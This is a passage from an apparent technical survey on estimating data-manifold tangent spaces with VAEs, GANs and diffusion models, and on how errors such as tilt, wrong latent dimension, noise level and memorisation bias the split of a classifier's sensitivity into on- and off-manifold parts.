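The sum of the first three terms was larger than the adversarial risk on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, consistent with the bound, but smaller on MNIST. The difference on MNIST may come from the nearby-normal risk, which has no formula that the paper could evaluate, or from in-manifold or normal errors that the search missed. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. Since the bound is a theorem, the experiment mainly tests the estimates.

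### Training with less normal perturbation

Yi and colleagues use tangent spaces from an autoencoder to limit how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. Their method, TART, makes an adversarial example for every image in a batch and measures the length of the perturbation's projection onto the tangent space. It then trains on the adversarial examples for the half of the batch with the longest projections, and on the original images for the other half.

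They tested the idea on a hemisphere in up to 400 dimensions, where the tangent spaces are known exactly. Keeping the adversarial examples with the largest tangential parts gave higher clean and robust accuracy than keeping those with the smallest in all 18 settings, although some differences were small. With 100 dimensions, four classes and ε = 0.03, keeping the largest gave 95.3 per cent clean accuracy and 63.1 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 91.9 and 57.5 per cent for keeping the smallest. Both versions used the same number of adversarial examples, so the difference must come from the choice of examples.

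On real images, the tangent spaces are only estimates. The table compares standard adversarial training with TART under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 81.5 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-10, TART | 83.5 | 36.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard adversarial training | 49.9 | 25.3 |
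| Tiny ImageNet, TART | 53.2 | 25.1 |

Without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 90.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56.0 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, so TART recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and about half on Tiny ImageNet. Robustness stayed about the same. TART also trains on half as many adversarial images, which could raise clean accuracy by itself, so the table isn't enough to determine how much of the gain comes from the tangent spaces.

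Yi and colleagues justify the choice with a bound: the clean and adversarial errors differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions of images, which measures how little they overlap. But images slightly off the manifold overlap with the clean data no more than images far from it. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer small normal parts to large ones, and the evidence for that preference comes from the experiments.

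## When a GAN or VAE has learned the wrong manifold

A split based on a decoder's Jacobian J_G is only as good as the match between the learned manifold and the data manifold. The learned manifold can slope the wrong way, have too few or too many dimensions, or leave out some kinds of image. Even a good manifold gives the wrong tangent space if a real input is represented by a badly chosen point on it. All of these errors cause leakage between the on-manifold and off-manifold parts, but they don't all bias the split in the same direction.

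### A tilted tangent plane

Consider a point with one tangent and one normal direction, where the network's gradient has a tangential part of length 1 and a normal part of length 10. An estimated tangent direction that is off by 10° mixes the two. Its measured tangential part is

cos 10° × 1 ± sin 10° × 10 = 0.98 ± 1.74,

which is 2.72 if the direction tilts one way and −0.75 if it tilts the other way. The squares are 7.4 and 0.6, with an average of 4.0, although the true value is 1. The squared normal part averages 97 instead of 100, so nothing on the normal side looks wrong.

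If the true tangential and normal parts have lengths T and N and the tilt is θ, the square of the measured tangential part averages cos²θ T² + sin²θ N². The table gives these averages for T = 1 and N = 10.

| Tilt | Squared tangential part (true value 1) | Squared normal part (true value 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1° | 1.03 | 99.97 |
| 5° | 1.75 | 99.2 |
| 10° | 3.99 | 97.0 |
| 20° | 12.6 | 88.4 |

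A small angular error in the learned tangent space inflates the measured on-manifold sensitivity when the network is steep off the manifold. It also inflates the measured off-manifold sensitivity when the network is steep along the manifold. For example, if the tangential sensitivity is T = 10 and the normal sensitivity is N = 1, a 10° tilt raises the measured squared normal part from 1 to about 4. Tilt therefore makes networks with opposite profiles look more alike than they are, which matters when comparing, for example, a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one.

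With many dimensions, the error depends on which normal directions the estimated tangent directions tilt towards. If each tangent direction tilts by θ towards a random normal direction, the measured squared sensitivity per tangent direction is cos²θ t + sin²θ n, where t and n are the true squared sensitivities per tangent and per normal direction. For the 1024-pixel digits, a gradient with a tangential fraction of 0.31 has t ≈ 11n, and a 10° tilt lowers the measured ratio only to about 10.7. The fourfold inflation requires a tilt towards the normal directions in which the network is steep. Such a tilt is possible because the classifier and the generator learn from the same images and may pick up the same smooth patterns.

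A learned surface can be very close to the data and still have the wrong slope. If the true surface is flat and the learned one has height 0.01 sin(50z), no point is off by more than 0.01, but the slope reaches 0.5, a tilt of about 27°.

There is little direct evidence about tilt on photographs, because their true tangent planes are unknown. In *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021) trained linear VAEs on data from flat subspaces with 3 to 12 dimensions, and the decoders always recovered the correct subspace. On CIFAR-10, however, the two sets of 10 tangents that Kumar and colleagues took from a single trained model differed by up to 85°. At least the weaker tangent directions of an image model may therefore be off by much more than 10°.

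### Too few latent dimensions

Suppose a classifier's squared sensitivity is 1 in each of 20 tangent directions and 0.01 in each of 1000 normal ones. The totals are 20 and 10, so two thirds of the squared sensitivity is on the manifold. If the generator captures only 10 of the 20 tangent directions, the other 10 count as normal. The tangent total then falls to 10, the normal total rises to 20, and the measured on-manifold share falls to one third.

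The tangential fraction falls from 0.82 to 0.58, and the normal value per direction rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Missing tangent directions always bias the split toward the normal part, because a gradient's projection onto part of the tangent space can't be longer than its projection onto the whole space.

The simplest cause is a latent code that is too short. A VAE can also drop directions when its code is long enough, because its decoder adds noise of variance γ to every pixel. In a linear VAE with a fixed γ, the best decoder uses only the directions in which the variance of the data exceeds γ. Suppose a faint texture typically changes 50 pixels by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. It moves the image by about 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71, so the variance in that direction is about 0.5. A linear VAE drops this texture if γ = 1 but keeps it if γ = 0.01. So √γ acts as a cutoff, like the noise level σ in a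 diffusion model.

*Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) reports that practitioners usually fix γ near 1, and suggests that this contributes to the blurriness of VAE images. A VAE can instead learn γ. Koehler and colleagues show that the best √γ for a given encoder and decoder is the root-mean-square reconstruction error per pixel, so a learned γ indicates roughly how much detail the model treats as noise.

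Outliers in the training data can also reduce the number of dimensions a model learns. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (2017) tested VAEs on synthetic data with a known manifold and increasing proportions of outliers. When the manifold had 20 dimensions and there were many outliers, the VAE learned a lower-dimensional approximation. In one experiment, it used all its latent dimensions until the proportion of outliers passed 30 per cent, then began to drop some.

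### Too many latent dimensions

Extra directions have the opposite effect. If the generator in the example has 40 tangent directions, but 20 of them are actually normal to the manifold, the on-manifold share rises only from 66.7 to 67.3 per cent. The ratio of tangent to normal sensitivity per direction, however, falls from 100 to about 50. If the classifier were equally sensitive in all 1020 directions, the extra 20 would double the on-manifold share from 2 to 4 per cent.

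In theory, a VAE should ignore the latent dimensions it doesn't need. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2023) calls a latent dimension active if the encoder's variance for it goes to zero as γ goes to zero, so the encoder determines its value precisely. The paper proves that a VAE at its global optimum has exactly k active dimensions if its code is long enough and the data lie on one manifold that can be smoothly flattened onto k-dimensional space. With fewer than k active dimensions, the reconstruction term of the loss grows like 1/γ. With more than k, the loss falls more slowly than it could, because m active dimensions give a loss of about (d − m) log γ. The decoder ignores the inactive dimensions, so they can't push generated images off the manifold.

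Trained VAEs don't always reach this optimum. Koehler and colleagues trained VAEs on two kinds of curved data, both padded with zeros to raise the ambient dimension. One was a sphere, and the other consisted of k Gaussian numbers plus an S-shaped function of their weighted sum. The table lists the average number of active latent dimensions, first with γ learned freely and then with γ kept above about 0.018.

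| Data | k | d | Length of code | Active dimensions | Active dimensions, γ limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere | 2 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sphere | 4 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Sphere | 6 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| S-shaped | 3 | 17 | 8 | 3.6 | 3 |
| S-shaped | 5 | 22 | 16 | 6.3 | 5 |
| S-shaped | 7 | 28 | 24 | 8 | 7 |

For the S-shaped data with k = 7, the VAE reconstructed its inputs almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.001, but its samples formed a shapeless Gaussian cloud around the S-shaped sheet. The learned surface contained the data but had an extra dimension that pointed straight off the true manifold, so a sensitivity split based on it would count that direction as on-manifold.

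This doesn't contradict the theorem by Zheng and colleagues, which is about the global optimum. With d = 28, a correct solution has a loss of about 21 log γ, and a solution with one extra dimension has about 20 log γ. Both go to minus infinity as γ shrinks, so training can settle on the worse solution while the loss keeps falling. The theorem doesn't cover spheres, because a whole sphere can't be flattened smoothly. Like a circle, a sphere needs one more code number than it has dimensions, unless several overlapping encoder–decoder pairs each describe a patch of it.

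Setting a lower limit on γ gave the correct number of dimensions on the S-shaped data and one too many on the spheres. When Koehler and colleagues reduced the limit to about 0.0003, the results again resembled those without a limit. Too large a γ drops real directions and too small a γ adds false ones, so trying several values is worthwhile.

The number of active dimensions can also overstate the number of tangent directions. On the sphere with k = 2 and d = 16, the VAE had five active dimensions, but its samples stayed within the three non-padding coordinates, so the five columns of J_G could span at most about three directions. The number of large singular values of J_G is a safer count.

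Newer estimators still disagree about the dimension of synthetic manifolds. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) compares an autoencoder built to estimate dimension with other methods on manifolds of known dimension. For a curved 6-dimensional manifold in 36 dimensions, the estimates range from 5.86 to 12.00.

The right number of dimensions can also differ between classes. Zheng and colleagues expect images of the digit 1 to need fewer dimensions than images of the digit 8, so a single code length may be too long for some classes and too short for others. They gave the decoder the class label and an attention layer that can switch latent dimensions on and off. This model learned the separate manifolds under certain circumstances.

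### Images and details that the generator never produces

A generator can leave out part of the data even when its latent code is long enough. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps in GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches. They used a network to label every pixel with one of 336 object classes, then compared the area each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. The church model produced too few people, cars and fences. They also summarised the mismatch as a single distance, which for bedrooms was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.6 between two samples of real images.

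The GANs left out some objects, such as people standing in front of a church, rather than drawing them badly. Realistic samples therefore don't rule out this fault. The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* still presents these findings in its account of what GANs omit.

For a photograph of a church with a person in it, the closest generated image may show the church without the person. The tangent space at that image has no direction that moves or turns a person, so the classifier's response to such changes is counted as off-manifold. A short latent code causes the same bias, but here it affects only some images, and an average can hide it. If the tangential fraction is 0.6 on nine tenths of the images and 0.1 on the rest, the mean is still 0.55. Reporting the fraction separately for each kind of image and inspecting the reconstructions of the images with the lowest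 fractions can reveal the problem.

Missing texture is harder to find. The labelling network recognises objects, so it would not detect missing film grain or skin pores. For a VAE, √γ indicates the size of the lost detail, but a GAN has no equivalent number. One option is to subtract a blurred copy from each image and compare how much detail remains in real and generated images, though equal amounts would not prove that the textures match.

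### A reconstruction in place of the input

Splitting sensitivity into on-manifold and off-manifold parts requires the tangent space at the real input x, but the decoder gives the tangent space at the reconstruction G(h(x)). These points can be far apart even if the images look alike. For example, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 per coordinate in a 3072-dimensional image is a distance of 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8.

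Part of this distance may run along the manifold, which turns the tangent space. On a surface that bends like a circle of radius R, a shift of length s along the surface turns the tangent by about s/R radians. If R is 1, a shift of 0.17 turns it by about 10°, and the split then has the same error as with the tilted plane.

Finding the code by optimisation avoids most of this shift if the search succeeds, but the search often fails for large generators. Bau and colleagues report that gradient descent on the code works for a 5-layer GAN. For a 15-layer Progressive GAN, it recovered neither the code nor the image, even when the GAN itself had generated the image.

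They therefore solved an easier problem, keeping only the later layers of the generator and searching for an input to those layers that reproduces the image. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and the search was more than 99 per cent accurate on generated images. If it fails on a photograph, the generator probably can't produce that photograph. This is useful for diagnosis, but the later layers can't replace the whole generator in the split. They can also produce images that the whole generator can't, so their Jacobian could add false tangent directions.

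Evaluating the classifier at the reconstruction instead can bias the result in either direction, because the classifier may be steeper or flatter there than at x. To check for this, one can take the gradient at both points and split each into on-manifold and off-manifold parts using the same tangent basis. If the on-manifold fractions differ a lot, neither reliably measures the classifier's behaviour at x.

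### Checks for a decoder's tangent space

Reconstruction error on held-out images can reveal directions and kinds of image that the generator is missing. A low error is weaker evidence that the manifold is right, because the VAE with an extra dimension reconstructed its data almost perfectly, and a surface with small ripples would do the same. The error also gives more weight to directions where the data vary more. Missing a texture direction with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared distance, even if the classifier responds to that direction more than to any other.

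Tilt is easier to detect with two generators trained from different random starting weights. Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be orthonormal bases for their tangent spaces at the same image. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are then the cosines of the angles between the two spaces. If the angles are about 10°, and the generators' errors are independent and equal in size, each generator is off by about 10°/√2 ≈ 7°. Large angles mean that at least one generator is wrong, but both can be wrong even when the angles are small, because they may omit the same objects.

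As a baseline for such angles, Kumar and colleagues found that all but the first pair of directions were at least 83° apart for two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 3072-dimensional space. Splitting the classifier's gradient with both bases is also useful, because a difference between the generators matters only if a large part of the gradient lies in the directions where they differ.

Training generators with different latent dimensions tests whether the code is too short or too long. We can return to the classifier with 20 true tangent directions and assume that each generator learns as many of them as its code allows, then fills any remaining entries with normal directions.

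| Length of code | On-manifold share | Tangent value per direction ÷ normal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33.3% | 50 |
| 20 (correct) | 66.7% | 100 |
| 40 | 67.3% | 50 |
| 80 | 68.7% | 26 |

The share stops rising steeply at 20, and the ratio peaks there. The result is unlikely to be as clear for photographs, because their variations range from strong to faint. The sweep also can't detect tilt. Each code length needs a newly trained generator, so some of the difference between two lengths may be random. Training several generators per length would show how much.

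Samples from the generator have known codes, so repeating the whole measurement on them requires no search for a code, and the tangent spaces are exact. If adversarial training raises the tangential fraction on both the samples and the real images, errors in the tangent spaces are a less likely explanation for the rise. But the samples lack anything that the generator leaves out.

The samples can also have the wrong distribution. Dai and Wipf show that a VAE can find the correct manifold without learning how densely the data cover each part of it. In one of Koehler and colleagues' linear examples, the largest variance was 16.4 in the data but 7.85 in the samples. The tangent spaces are still correct, but averages over the samples reflect a less varied dataset. Dai and Wipf address this by training a second, smaller VAE on the codes of the original one and drawing new codes from it.

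Training a second generator of the same kind on samples from the first also makes it possible to measure tilt directly. The first generator's tangent spaces are then the ground truth, and the angles between them and the second generator's tangent spaces are the second generator's errors. Splitting a classifier's gradient with both sets of tangent spaces shows how much leakage these errors cause. Generated images are probably easier to learn than photographs, so the errors on real data are likely to be larger.

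## When a diffusion model's score is wrong

With a diffusion model, the tangent and normal directions used to split a gradient depend on how the learned score changes around the input. Finding them doesn't require a long enough latent code or a reconstruction of the input. Stanczuk and colleagues name two sources of error in these directions. The approximation error is the difference between the network's score and the true one. The geometric error comes from using a noise level above zero, so it would remain even with a perfect network. Lowering the noise reduces the geometric error but makes the score harder to learn.

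### Random and shared errors

To test the effect of approximation error, Stanczuk and colleagues trained a model on a 25-dimensional sphere and added random noise to every score vector it returned. As the noise increased, the tangent singular values rose and the gap shrank, but the gap stayed visible at the correct position as long as the noise vector was less than half as long as the score vector.

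This threshold is roughly as expected. If the sphere lies in 100 dimensions, as in their other tests, and the noise is half as long as the score, the largest tangent singular value should be about 0.54 × √K/σ and the smallest normal one about 0.62 × √K/σ.

A trained network's errors are unlikely to be random in this way, because a smooth network makes similar errors at similar inputs. Suppose the same error vector, again half as long as the score, appears at every noisy copy. It produces a single singular value of about 4.3 × √K/σ, three times the largest normal one. The largest drop in the singular values comes right after it, so the estimated dimension is 99 instead of 25. Subtracting the average score removes this error completely, but it can't remove an error that changes systematically from copy to copy.

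### How an error tilts the tangent space

If the score's error varies systematically around the input, the score's derivative, which is the log-density Hessian H, is also wrong. The eigenvalues of σ²H have magnitudes near 0 for tangent directions and near 1 for normal ones, so the spectral gap is about 1 at any suitable noise level σ.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, limits how far the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can turn when the matrix changes. Let ‖E‖ be the largest factor by which the error E in σ²H stretches any vector. If ‖E‖ is less than half the gap, the tilt θ of the tangent space satisfies

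sin 2θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap.

For small errors, the tilt in radians is therefore at most about the error divided by the gap. An error of 0.1 with a gap of 1 can tilt the tangent space by up to about 6°.

Suppose there is one tangent and one normal direction, and the true σ²H has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the network's version has rows (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), its tangent direction is off by 5.7°. For a classifier gradient with a tangential part of length 1 and a normal part of length 10, the measured squared tangential part then averages 1.96 over the two ways the direction can tilt, almost double the true value of 1.

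The 0.1 entries cause the tilt because they mix the two directions. An error that only lowers the normal eigenvalue from 1 to 0.9 doesn't turn the eigenvectors at all. The two ways of splitting a gradient are therefore vulnerable to different errors:

- Projecting onto the eigenvectors is unaffected by the wrong eigenvalue, but the tilt doubles the result.
- The product gᵀAg, where A is the denoiser's Jacobian, is −1 for one tilt and 3 for the other, which averages to the correct value of 1. But lowering the normal eigenvalue to 0.9 raises it from 1 to 11.

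Computing both is an easy check. gᵀAg should be a squared length, which can't be negative, so a negative value always shows that the score's derivative is wrong.

Osada argues correctly that errors in the score hardly affect LHSD's estimate of the dimension, because its filter is flat on both sides of the gap, but these errors do affect the directions. In the example, the network's eigenvalues are −0.01 and 1.01, so the filter counts one tangent direction almost exactly, although that direction is off by 6°. Accurate counts from LHSD are therefore not evidence that its filter projects a gradient accurately.

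Faint tangent directions tilt more because their eigenvalues are closer to the normal ones. The table shows the tilt caused by the same 0.1 entries for Gaussian data on a flat manifold.

| Standard deviation of the data along the tangent direction | Noise level σ | Gap | Tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 5.7° |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 22.5° |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 5.9° |

In many dimensions, entries far smaller than 0.1 can add up to the same tilt. With d = 3072 and k = 144, each tangent direction can mix with 2928 normal ones. An error of 0.002 in each of the 2928 corresponding entries tilts the direction by about 6°, because 0.002 × √2928 ≈ 0.11. As with a decoder, the tilt changes the split only a little if it is towards random normal directions, but a lot if it is towards normal directions in which the classifier is steep.

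### Noise that is too high

Too much noise makes tangent directions look normal to the manifold, so the split understates on-manifold sensitivity. This can happen when the data vary less than the noise along some tangent directions. Stanczuk and colleagues tested this on a 10-dimensional sphere in 100 dimensions. They drew the angles that determine each point's position from a Gaussian, so that the points clustered in one region, and took the largest dimension estimate from 1000 points. That estimate was 11 for evenly spread points, 10 for angles with a variance of 1 or 0.75, and 7 for a variance of 0.5.

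The estimate of 7 may be reasonable for the noise level used. In the usual spherical parametrization, some of a point's coordinates are products of many sines. When the angles are small, these products can be far smaller than 0.01, the model's lowest noise level. The data then vary much less than the noise in those directions, even though the sphere has 10 dimensions.

Stanczuk and colleagues also computed singular values at 500 images of each MNIST digit and reported the largest dimension estimate for that digit. A considerable number of the images gave lower estimates. They argue that errors can easily lower the estimate but are unlikely to raise it much. This doesn't hold in general, since the same method greatly overestimated the dimension in Osada's comparison and on Tempczyk's images of arrows.

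Curvature is the other cause. On a surface with a radius of curvature of 0.1, the tangent turns by 6° over a distance of σ = 0.01 but by 57° over σ = 0.1. The spectral gap can also close quickly as the noise rises. On curved 900-dimensional data, Osada found a distinct gap at a diffusion time of 0.60 that had closed by 0.65, on a scale from 0 for clean data to 1 for almost pure noise.

Curvature also affects the score at the clean image, which Srinivas and Bordt used as a reference for a classifier's gradient. In *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2025) show that as the noise goes to zero, the score at a point on the manifold approaches the gradient of the log-density along the manifold plus a perpendicular term that depends on the curvature. On a k-dimensional sphere of radius R, this term has length k/(2R), which is 7.2 for k = 144 and R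 = 10. So unless the manifold is flat, even a perfect score at a clean image can have a considerable component perpendicular to the manifold.

### Noise that is too low

As the noise level σ falls, the normal part of the score grows like 1/σ while the tangential part stays bounded, and Liu and colleagues show why this makes the network hard to train. The training loss is a squared error, so it splits into normal and tangential parts, as a gradient does. At σ = 0.01, the score typically has a size of about 100 in each normal direction and perhaps 1 in each tangent direction. A 1 per cent error in a normal direction therefore adds as much to the loss as a 100 per cent error in a tangent direction.

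Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained model mainly captures the manifold, not how the data are distributed on it. A split needs only the manifold's directions, but it can still be wrong because the network has to represent a very steep function. Many diffusion models predict the added noise, which keeps the output at a size of about 1. This output must still change at a rate of 1/σ in every normal direction, which is 10 at σ = 0.1 and 1000 at σ = 0.001. If the network's output can't change faster than 200, the normal eigenvalues of σ²H at σ = 0.001 are 0.2 instead of 1. The denoiser's Jacobian then has an eigenvalue of 0.8 instead of 0 in every normal direction, so a split that uses it counts 80 per cent of the normal component as tangent.

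In this case the split overstates on-manifold sensitivity. Osada's results on shapes mapped into 784 dimensions are consistent with this, because the largest-drop rule tended to overestimate the dimension at low noise. Data with some thickness in the normal directions produce the same bias even with a perfect score, so an overestimate alone doesn't show whether the cause is an error in the score or the thickness of the data.

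Networks can also make the score too steep. On the same shapes, FLIPD gave negative dimensions at diffusion times below about 0.06 (σ ≈ 0.2 in Osada's noise schedule). He attributes this to the steep fall of the density in the normal directions. However, an exact score can't give a negative value, because FLIPD is then the trace of the denoiser's Jacobian, which is a sum of variances, plus σ² times the squared length of the score. The learned normal eigenvalues must therefore have been too large on average. LHSD's filter ignores this kind of error.

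Liu and colleagues propose two remedies. One adds extra noise in the normal directions during training, which reduces the normal part of the score. The other trains only the tangential part when the noise is low. Both need the equations that define the manifold, which are known for a sphere but not for photographs, so neither can be used to split a classifier's gradient on photographs. If those equations were known, the tangent space could be computed from them directly.

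### A derivative that isn't symmetric

The derivative of a trained score network is generally not symmetric, because the architecture usually doesn't force the network's d outputs to be the gradient of a single function.

In the example with one tangent and one normal direction, suppose the network's version of σ²H has the rows (0, 0.2) and (0, 1). Three reasonable ways to find the tangent direction now give different answers. The last column again uses a gradient with a tangential part of length 1 and a normal part of length 10.

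| Source of the tangent direction | Tilt | Measured squared tangential part, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The movement of the input that changes the score least | 0° | 1.0 |
| The average of the matrix and its transpose | 5.7° | 2.0 |
| The score vectors at many noisy copies | 11.3° | 4.8 |

The first row corresponds to the right singular vectors, which Saito and Matsubara's metric uses, and the last row to the left singular vectors, which Stanczuk and colleagues' algorithm finds. The right singular vectors aren't better in general, because the tilts in the first and last rows would swap if the 0.2 were in the other off-diagonal position.

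A quick test is to compute both Ag and Aᵀg for the classifier's gradient g, which takes one forward-mode and one reverse-mode pass. A large disagreement between them shows that at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which is better without knowing the true tangent space. For g = (1, 10), the results are (−1, 0) and (1, −0.2), while the true tangential part is (1, 0).

Training a network with a single output and using its gradient as the score avoids the asymmetry. The score's derivative is then symmetric by construction, but it can still be wrong. The matrix in the earlier example was symmetric, yet it tilted the tangent space by 5.7°.

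### Memorised images

A diffusion model can fit its training loss too well. The training set is a finite number of separate points, so the score with the lowest loss leads back to those points. At very low noise, this score points from any location to the nearest training image, and every direction away from that image appears normal to the data manifold. The estimated dimension is then 0, and the split counts all of the classifier's sensitivity as off-manifold.

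Diffusion models can memorise small training sets completely, in which case they don't generalise. In *Losing dimensions* (2024), Achilli, Ventura and colleagues cite *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), among others, for this memorisation result, and ask whether memorisation sets in suddenly or gradually. They used models trained on subsets of five image datasets, with 38 subset sizes per dataset, from 2 images to the full dataset, and estimated the dimension from the score's singular values at one low noise level.

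The estimated dimension was stable for training sets of about 10,000 images or more. It declined smoothly as the set shrank from about 10,000 to 1000 images, and approached zero for smaller sets. The table shows the range of training-set sizes over which, according to the paper, models change from memorising to generalising.

| Dataset | Start of the change | End of the change | Full dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
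| MNIST | 4000 | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4000 | 16,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |
| CelebA-HQ | 2000 | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| LSUN-Churches | 2000 | 16,000 | 126,227 |

These limits probably depend on training time and on the networks, which had 24 to 62 million parameters. A specialised dataset of a few thousand images, as is common in medicine, would still be well inside the range.

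The evidence for the trend is stronger than for the exact dimensions, because the estimates depend on a threshold and on the number of leading singular values to skip, and Achilli and colleagues chose both separately for each dataset. They also describe measuring the dimension around x = 0, although their algorithm starts from a data point. If the pixel values run from −1 to 1, x = 0 is a uniform grey image, and the dimension there may differ from that near a real photograph.

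Their theory predicts that models lose the directions with the most variation first. They tested this on flat data with seven tangent directions in a 30-dimensional space, two with variance 1 and five with variance 0.3. They trained a network on 500 points. As they lowered the noise level, the score first revealed the two broad directions, then all seven, and then only the five narrower ones. By then the network had memorised where the training points lay along the two broad directions. This may happen because the same number of points leaves wider gaps along a direction in which the data are more spread out.

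Memorisation and high noise therefore both cause tangential sensitivity to be counted as normal (off-manifold), but in different directions. Too much noise hides faint variations, such as a subtle texture, while memorisation first removes the broadest ones, which might be overall brightness or object size.

Realistic samples don't rule out memorisation, because a model that has memorised its training set produces perfect copies of it. Achilli and colleagues report that images from models in the intermediate range looked foggy and pale, then became clear again once the models copied the training data. They didn't see this pattern clearly for faces.

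A model trained on a large dataset can still memorise individual images. Osada tested this on a publicly available diffusion model for CIFAR-10:

1. He generated 200,000 images and ranked them by their similarity to training images.
2. He inspected the most similar ones by hand and identified 126 as memorised.
3. He selected a comparison set of images that were not memorised. Simple images tend to have a lower dimension, so he kept only images whose PNG files were within 1992 bits of the memorised images' average size.
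4. He estimated the local dimension of both sets with LHSD.

The memorised images had lower estimated dimensions than the images in the comparison set. A randomly chosen memorised image had a lower estimate than a randomly chosen comparison image 99.87 per cent of the time (the AUROC).

Memorisation is a reason to measure the sensitivity split on held-out images. Near a memorised training image, the split counts real variation as off-manifold, so the tangential fractions on training images may be too low even if the model is accurate elsewhere. The 126 near copies Osada found are only 0.06 per cent of the images he generated, but he inspected only the most similar candidates, and a model can partly memorise an image without producing a near copy.

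However, a low local dimension is sometimes accurate. Achilli and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes memorisation caused by overfitting from memorisation caused by the data distribution. If a dataset contains many near-identical copies of one picture, the data vary little around it, so it is correct to count changes to that picture as off-manifold.

### Models with a compressed code

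Stable Diffusion's score is defined on its autoencoder's code, so using the score directly splits sensitivity to changes in that code, not to changes in the pixels. For 512 × 512 images, Osada estimated the dimension in a code of about 16,000 numbers, while the images have 786,432 pixel values. About 98 per cent of the independent directions in pixel space therefore have no counterpart in the code.

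Suppose the code has one tangent coordinate a and one normal coordinate b, and the decoder returns the three pixels (2a, b, 0). A classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, 1, 5). Only the first pixel direction is tangent, so the tangential fraction is 1/√27 ≈ 0.19, well below the chance level of √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. The gradient with respect to the code is (2, 1), and its tangential fraction is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, above the chance level of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

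The code's fraction is higher because the decoder stretches the tangent direction and can't change the third pixel, to which the classifier is most sensitive. Splitting the sensitivity in the code space therefore leaves out any sensitivity to changes the decoder can't produce, such as random pixel noise, and will often make a classifier look better aligned with the manifold than it is.

Osada follows Kamkari and colleagues in assuming that the encoder is continuous and so preserves the structure of the data. This assumption can justify using the latent code to estimate the number of tangent directions, apart from fine detail that the autoencoder discards. But the encoder changes lengths and angles, and the tangential fraction depends on both, so a pixel gradient still has to be split in pixel space.

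### Checks on a learned score

Repeating the split at several noise levels can show that the noise is too high or too low, or that the model has memorised images, but it can't reveal a tilt.

| Fault | Measured on-manifold sensitivity | Estimated dimension as the noise falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise too high | Too low | Rises towards a plateau |
| Noise too low for the network or for the thickness of the data | Too high | Rises from the plateau towards d |
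| Memorisation | Too low | Falls from the plateau towards 0 |
| Tilted tangent space | Too high if the classifier is steeper off the manifold | No change |

For photographs there may be no plateau, because their variations come in every size.

A plot of the eigenvalues of σ²H is useful for their positions as well as for any gap between them. For the true score, A = I − σ²H is a covariance matrix divided by σ², so its eigenvalues can't be negative and those of σ²H can't exceed 1. For thin data, the normal eigenvalues should also be close to 1. A cluster at 0.7 means that either the score is wrong or the data have some thickness at that noise level, while a cluster at 1.2 can only come from a wrong score. But a clean gap doesn't rule out a tilt, since the 6° tilt in the earlier example moved the eigenvalues by only 0.01.

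The denoising error on held-out images gives a check that needs no derivatives. The mean squared error of the best possible denoiser, divided by σ², equals the average trace of A, which is approximately the number of tangent directions at that noise level. For the line in three dimensions at σ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.99. The network's error is at least that of the best denoiser, so its held-out error divided by σ² is an upper limit on the average number of tangent directions.

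If the dimension estimated from the score's derivative is far above this limit, the derivative is wrong, and if it is far below, the model may have memorised its training images. Suppose a model that has memorised its training set is given a held-out image and returns the nearest training image, which is at a distance of 5. At σ = 0.01, the squared error divided by σ² is 25/0.0001 = 250,000, far more than the image's 3072 dimensions.

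A more demanding test is to train two diffusion models on separate halves of the training data, with no images in common, and compare their tangent spaces at held-out images. One can compute the angles between the two spaces, and their effect on the split between the classifier's on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity, as for two GANs or VAEs. Two models that have memorised different images will disagree, because each model's score points toward its own training images.

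Training a model on each half of the data can also cause the memorisation that the comparison is meant to detect. Half of MNIST is 30,000 images and half of CelebA-HQ is 15,000, both just inside the range in which Achilli and colleagues' models had not fully stopped memorising. If the two models disagree, a model trained on all the data may still be sound. Training on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the data shows whether the tangent spaces stop changing as the data grows.

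Agreement between the halves shows that the result doesn't depend on which half the model was trained on, but it doesn't show that the result is correct. The two models have the same architecture, loss and noise schedule, so they can make the same mistakes. If neither network can represent a steep enough score at low noise, both will count the same normal directions as tangent. Using a different architecture for one half makes the test stricter, since architecture can affect the result, as it did for FLIPD's estimates. Both halves also come from the same collection, so if every image has the same compression artefacts, both models will learn these as part of the manifold.

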